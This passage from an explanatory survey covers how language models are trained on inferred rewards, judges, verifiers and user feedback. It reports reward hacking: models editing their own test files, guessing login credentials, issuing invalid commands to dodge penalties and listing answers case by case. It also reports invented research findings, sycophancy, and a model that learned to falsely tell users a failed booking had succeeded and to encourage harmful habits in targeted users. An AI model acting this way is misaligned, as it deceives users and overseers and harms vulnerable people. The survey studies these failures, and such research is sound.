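| Bou and colleagues | Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
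| Bou and colleagues | Write code that reaches a target number | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Bou and colleagues | Derive a molecule's chemical formula | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The inferred reward beat imitation in every row but the last. Bou and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters less in the chemistry task, so a model can learn it well from the answers alone. Imitation also takes much less compute, so it is worth trying first.

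The results against a verifier are mixed. RARO nearly matched the verifier on the number puzzle but scored 8.7 points lower on general maths with the larger model. Bou and colleagues' method matched the verifier within the margin of error on multiplication and code, and clearly beat it on chemistry. They may have done better than RARO because their judges were larger, they trained for longer or their tasks were narrower. They did not test general maths. They also trained for longer with the judge than with the verifier, so their table doesn't compare the two methods with the same amount of computing.

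A judge's estimate of the reward can work better than the exact reward, probably because the judge gives partial credit. On multiplication and code, it tended to score wrong answers higher when they were closer to the right number. If all of the model's attempts at a chemistry question are wrong, a verifier gives each of them 0 and the model learns nothing, but the judge can still rank them.

### Looking right and being right

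The inferred reward measures how much an answer resembles the work of experts, which is not always the same as its quality. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were studying for one, saw each abstract beside the real one and tried to spot the fake. They picked the wrong one 55% of the time when the trained model had written the fake, 37% when GPT-5.6 Sol had, and 27% when Claude Opus 5 had.

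In some of the later abstracts, the model based its hypotheses on preliminary findings. Real applicants do this too, but the model had no findings, so it must have made them up. The judge saw only titles and abstracts, so it could not penalise invented findings. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the model and the judge real research results.

Damani and colleagues found a similar limit in bug fixing. They trained a discriminator to tell human repairs from the model's, and used its output as the only reward. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but it fixed no more bugs than before. The correctness of an edit is harder to see in an example than its size. The same happened on the code task from the table, where their discriminator was the same size as the model it trained. Bou and colleagues succeeded on a version of that task with a 32-billion-parameter judge, but their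 smaller judges stalled or got worse. So whether a judge can infer what makes an answer correct may depend on its size.

Damani and colleagues' main method multiplies the two rewards:

reward = (1 if the tests pass, 0 if not) × (probability that a human wrote the answer)

The reward is the product of the verifier's test result and a score for how human the answer looks, so an answer that fails the tests earns nothing. Training on this reward raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier's result alone, and kept the edits small.

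### When the score rises and quality falls

In over-optimisation, the score a model gets from a learned reward model keeps rising during training while the true quality of its answers gets worse. Bou and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) as evidence that fixed reward models are vulnerable to it.

The optimal-policy formula behind DPO shows how it can happen. Suppose a model starts out giving a mediocre answer 60% of the time, a good one 39.9% of the time, and a flashy but useless one 0.1% of the time. The good answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The reward model scores the mediocre and good answers correctly but gives the flashy one a 2. The developer then trains the model harder by lowering β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting point.

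| Penalty (β) | Good answers | Flashy answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.4% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 6% | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 27% | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At first both averages rise, because the model replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Then the flashy answer becomes the most common. A developer who had tested the reward model on the original model's answers would have found only one error in a thousand, so such a test can miss the flaw, as it did for the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

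Bou and colleagues trained a model to write biomedical abstracts without telling it the subject. The reward came from a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each abstract with a real one and chose which was genuine. The judge was told in its instructions that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, which is ecology rather than medicine. When the judge kept learning alongside the model, almost all the abstracts were biomedical, and they covered a range of topics.

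### Which rewards hold up best

Rule-based verifiers seem to be more reliable sources of reward than fixed language-model judges, mainly because they rarely accept a wrong answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with a rule checker only fell short of the accuracy it could have reached, whereas with a judge fine-tuned for the task, the reward began to diverge from true accuracy after about 450 steps. In another study, half of the training runs that used a judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

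But models can exploit a rule-based reward that doesn't test everything the task requires. In one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether their predictions were right. Models learned to list the answers case by case, and the reward diverged from true performance after about 250 steps. In the code task from the previous sections, Damani and colleagues let the model edit the file containing its tests. When they trained it on the test results alone, more than 96% of its answers exploited this, and a stronger penalty for drifting did not help. When they multiplied the test results by the discriminator's output, the share fell to 1%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same exploit.

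While training Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments not used in training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

Updating a judge during training helps, but some text may still fool it. One team retrained a judge on strings of text that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31% of the time.

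It is less clear whether ratings or comparisons hold up better when a model is trained on them. Wang and colleagues' matched test measured accuracy on fixed responses, so it doesn't answer the question. Ratings may have one advantage, because their scale has a maximum. If the flashy answer in the example could score no higher than a perfect answer's 1, the model would keep giving one flashy answer for every 399 good ones, however hard the developer trained it. A Bradley–Terry reward has no maximum, so an odd answer could score higher than every good one. A rating model's predictions can also fall outside its scale, though, so a developer would have to cap them to get this protection.

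## Can a language model learn from how its users behave?

Raters, test writers and experts all have to do extra work before a language model can learn from them. A model's users supply more evidence through their reactions to its answers, with almost no extra work. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions several such signals, including thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the tone of the next message and whether the user returns the next day.

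| What the assistant records | Kind of evidence | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Volunteered label | The user may be reacting to the tone |
| Complaint or rephrased request | Logged behaviour | The user may have changed their mind |
| Accepted code suggestion | Logged behaviour | The user may accept it only to rewrite it |
| Ignored code suggestion | Logged behaviour | The user may not have looked at it |
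| Code that stays in the project | Logged behaviour | Nobody may have noticed the bug |
| Abandoned chat | Logged behaviour | The user may have got what they needed |

Complaints count as logged behaviour here because someone who complains usually wants a better answer and isn't trying to grade the last one.

### Complaints in chat logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test models, and WildChat comes from a free service whose users shared their conversations in return. They defined feedback broadly, including rephrased requests and requests for missing information as well as outright complaints. In 108 hand-labelled conversations, 43 of the 74 second messages in LMSYS contained feedback, as did 30 of the 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on,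 109 of 111 messages did, though praise was rare throughout.

Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find more examples of feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The praise it found was also a poor sign of quality, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request. They therefore concentrated on complaints.

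GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each request that had drawn a complaint. In one version the prompt contained only the request, and in the other it also included the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models on 20,000 conversations' worth of one kind of answer or the other. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

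| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint raised scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered them in all four WildBench comparisons. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any training, and training it on the answers based on complaints lowered that score.

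One explanation is that users who complain often ask for something their original request didn't mention. If someone asks for a graph and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the new training example teaches the model to add labels unprompted. Guessing what the user wants may help with a short, vague question, but a model that has learned to guess may follow a long, detailed request less closely. Liu and colleagues also suggest that WildBench may be too hard for this kind of training to help.

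Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual scoring hides the value of feedback. They asked models to revise answers from real chats with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the rate at which a large model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and a small model's rate from 26% to 53%. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

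The figures for real chats are shaky, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a revision had worked. Agreement was much better on answers where the researchers had planted errors, and feedback helped there too. The experiments show that complaints contain useful information about the answer at hand, but not that a model trained on one user's complaints will serve the next user better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only about 48% of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement, not pointing out a fault in the recipe.

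### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that uses complaints without writing new answers or training a reward model. The method relies on the fact that a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user points out that they had asked for YES or NO only. The method now calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once with the conversation as it stood and once with the user's complaint added to the prompt. Each token gets

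advantage = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.70 to 0.05. The advantages are then 0.12 and −2.64. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so on similar requests the model will tend to stop after one word, even without the complaint in its input. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

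If the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change. For example, when a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero.

As with DPO, leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the assumptions about behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for an idealised user and an idealised model, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's reward for it minus a correction term. But a real user may object to a correct answer, and if the model treats the objection as valid, training will make that answer less likely.

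The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier team had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations picked at random.

| Test | Before | Selected chats | Random chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
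| Arena-Hard (maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. Training on random chats produced smaller gains and slightly worse results in maths and code. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Training it to imitate the logged answers instead lowered its score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from what users wrote in reply.

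The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. This is useful for a personal assistant but risky for a model that everyone shares, because one user's preference for vegan pasta could change the recipes other users get.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system, SLIFT, splits a message into parts and checks, for each part, whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. If so, as with a factual correction, the model learns it as a default. An optional refinement, such as a wish for a kitchen analogy, goes to a second module that determines when something similar would suit a later request. SLIFT learns nothing from parts unrelated to the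 original request, such as a sudden demand for a poem.

### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers' reactions are easier to record. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the model on these choices in 2025. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

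0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A designer who minds interruptions more can raise that threshold by changing the numbers. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

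A rejection may mean very little, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of the system that records a rejection whenever the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can turn users' reactions into rewards and release an updated model about every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

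Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, the training system threw out any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward both times.

### Scale, silence and privacy

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any company could pay people to judge. Training on real users also provides realistic evidence and removes the need to simulate them, which Jackson and colleagues point out is much harder than simulating a computer.

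The people who react may still be a poor sample of users. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often in personal conversations and often to say goodbye. A method that learns from the user's next message misses everyone who doesn't send one. Of the roughly 20,000 selected WildChat conversations, about 6,000 ended after a single answer, and the log doesn't show whether those users were satisfied or had given up.

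Training on conversations also carries a privacy risk, since a model may later reveal what someone told it. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about their own approach, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent. Another option is to keep the data on the user's device and train a small model there, but it is then unclear who would check what the model learns.

### Learning on the job

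*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a model, with 0.6 billion parameters, over simulated periods of two weeks to a year. Each day the model handled 30 requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer responded. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The experiments differed mainly in the judge. The table gives average scores out of 100 on tasks the model never trained on. These scores started at about 13.

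| Who decided what counted as a success | Day 14 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's own record of the outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the customer's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model reading the reaction | 23 | Not tested |
| The same, but ignoring unclear reactions | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

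Models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then declined. The separate reader scored some failures as successes because customers thanked the assistant warmly for trying before they left, even though it hadn't bought anything. In three of five runs, the assistant learned from these mislabeled failures on the first night, and its score fell almost to zero.

An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite failures for successes, down from 15.8%, and four of its five runs were close to the best possible result after two weeks. Their performance then declined, although nearly all their lessons were correct. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from about two attempts a day instead of twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

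In WebShop, the customer always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp then used a customer-service test in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database the customer never sees. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant for incorrect changes. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. On airline tasks, a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from customers' reactions, but rose from 28% to 35% when it learned from the true outcome.

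Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only when the user could check the result. The airline comparison is good evidence for this, because both versions practised the same tasks and differed in what they counted as success. However, each version had only three runs, and even training on the true outcome lowered the larger model's score across all types of task from 23% to 13%. The customers were simulated, and in WebShop the model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. A more capable model might also be less easily damaged by one bad night of training.

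### When users reward flattery

Users' feedback can be misleading even when they can see the result. For example, a user can read a flattering answer in full and still give it a thumbs-up.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update made several changes at once, the account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem.

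The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

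A direct label can have the same bias as engagement data, because a thumbs-up records what pleased someone at that moment, much as a click does. Few people volunteer labels, but the bias can remain even when everyone is asked. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) asked people directly for their judgments and found that they rated flattering responses as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

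Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users would volunteer a heart reaction to a response from Meta's assistant. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and measured the effect of giving it more weight.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | — | — | 0.7% |
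| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages that said goodbye had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the model began ending conversations for no reason, a mild case of over-optimisation. It also became more cheerful. The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, about 280 extra per million messages. Hearts contain some information about satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

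### Influencing the person who supplies the reward

An assistant can earn a thumbs-up by doing what the user wants or by changing what the user believes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to see which strategy it would learn. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

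In another task, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only some of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. Even when these were 2% of all users, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Maximising the reward requires this, because these users reward bad advice more than sensible advice and the others reward it less. A developer who tested the model on typical users would find nothing wrong.

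Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated users were easier to exploit than most real people, but their argument holds if even a few real users respond the same way. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some tasks, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

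Cursor is more optimistic and argues that real users expose cheating because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but much less plausible for a booking that the user won't check until they reach the airport.
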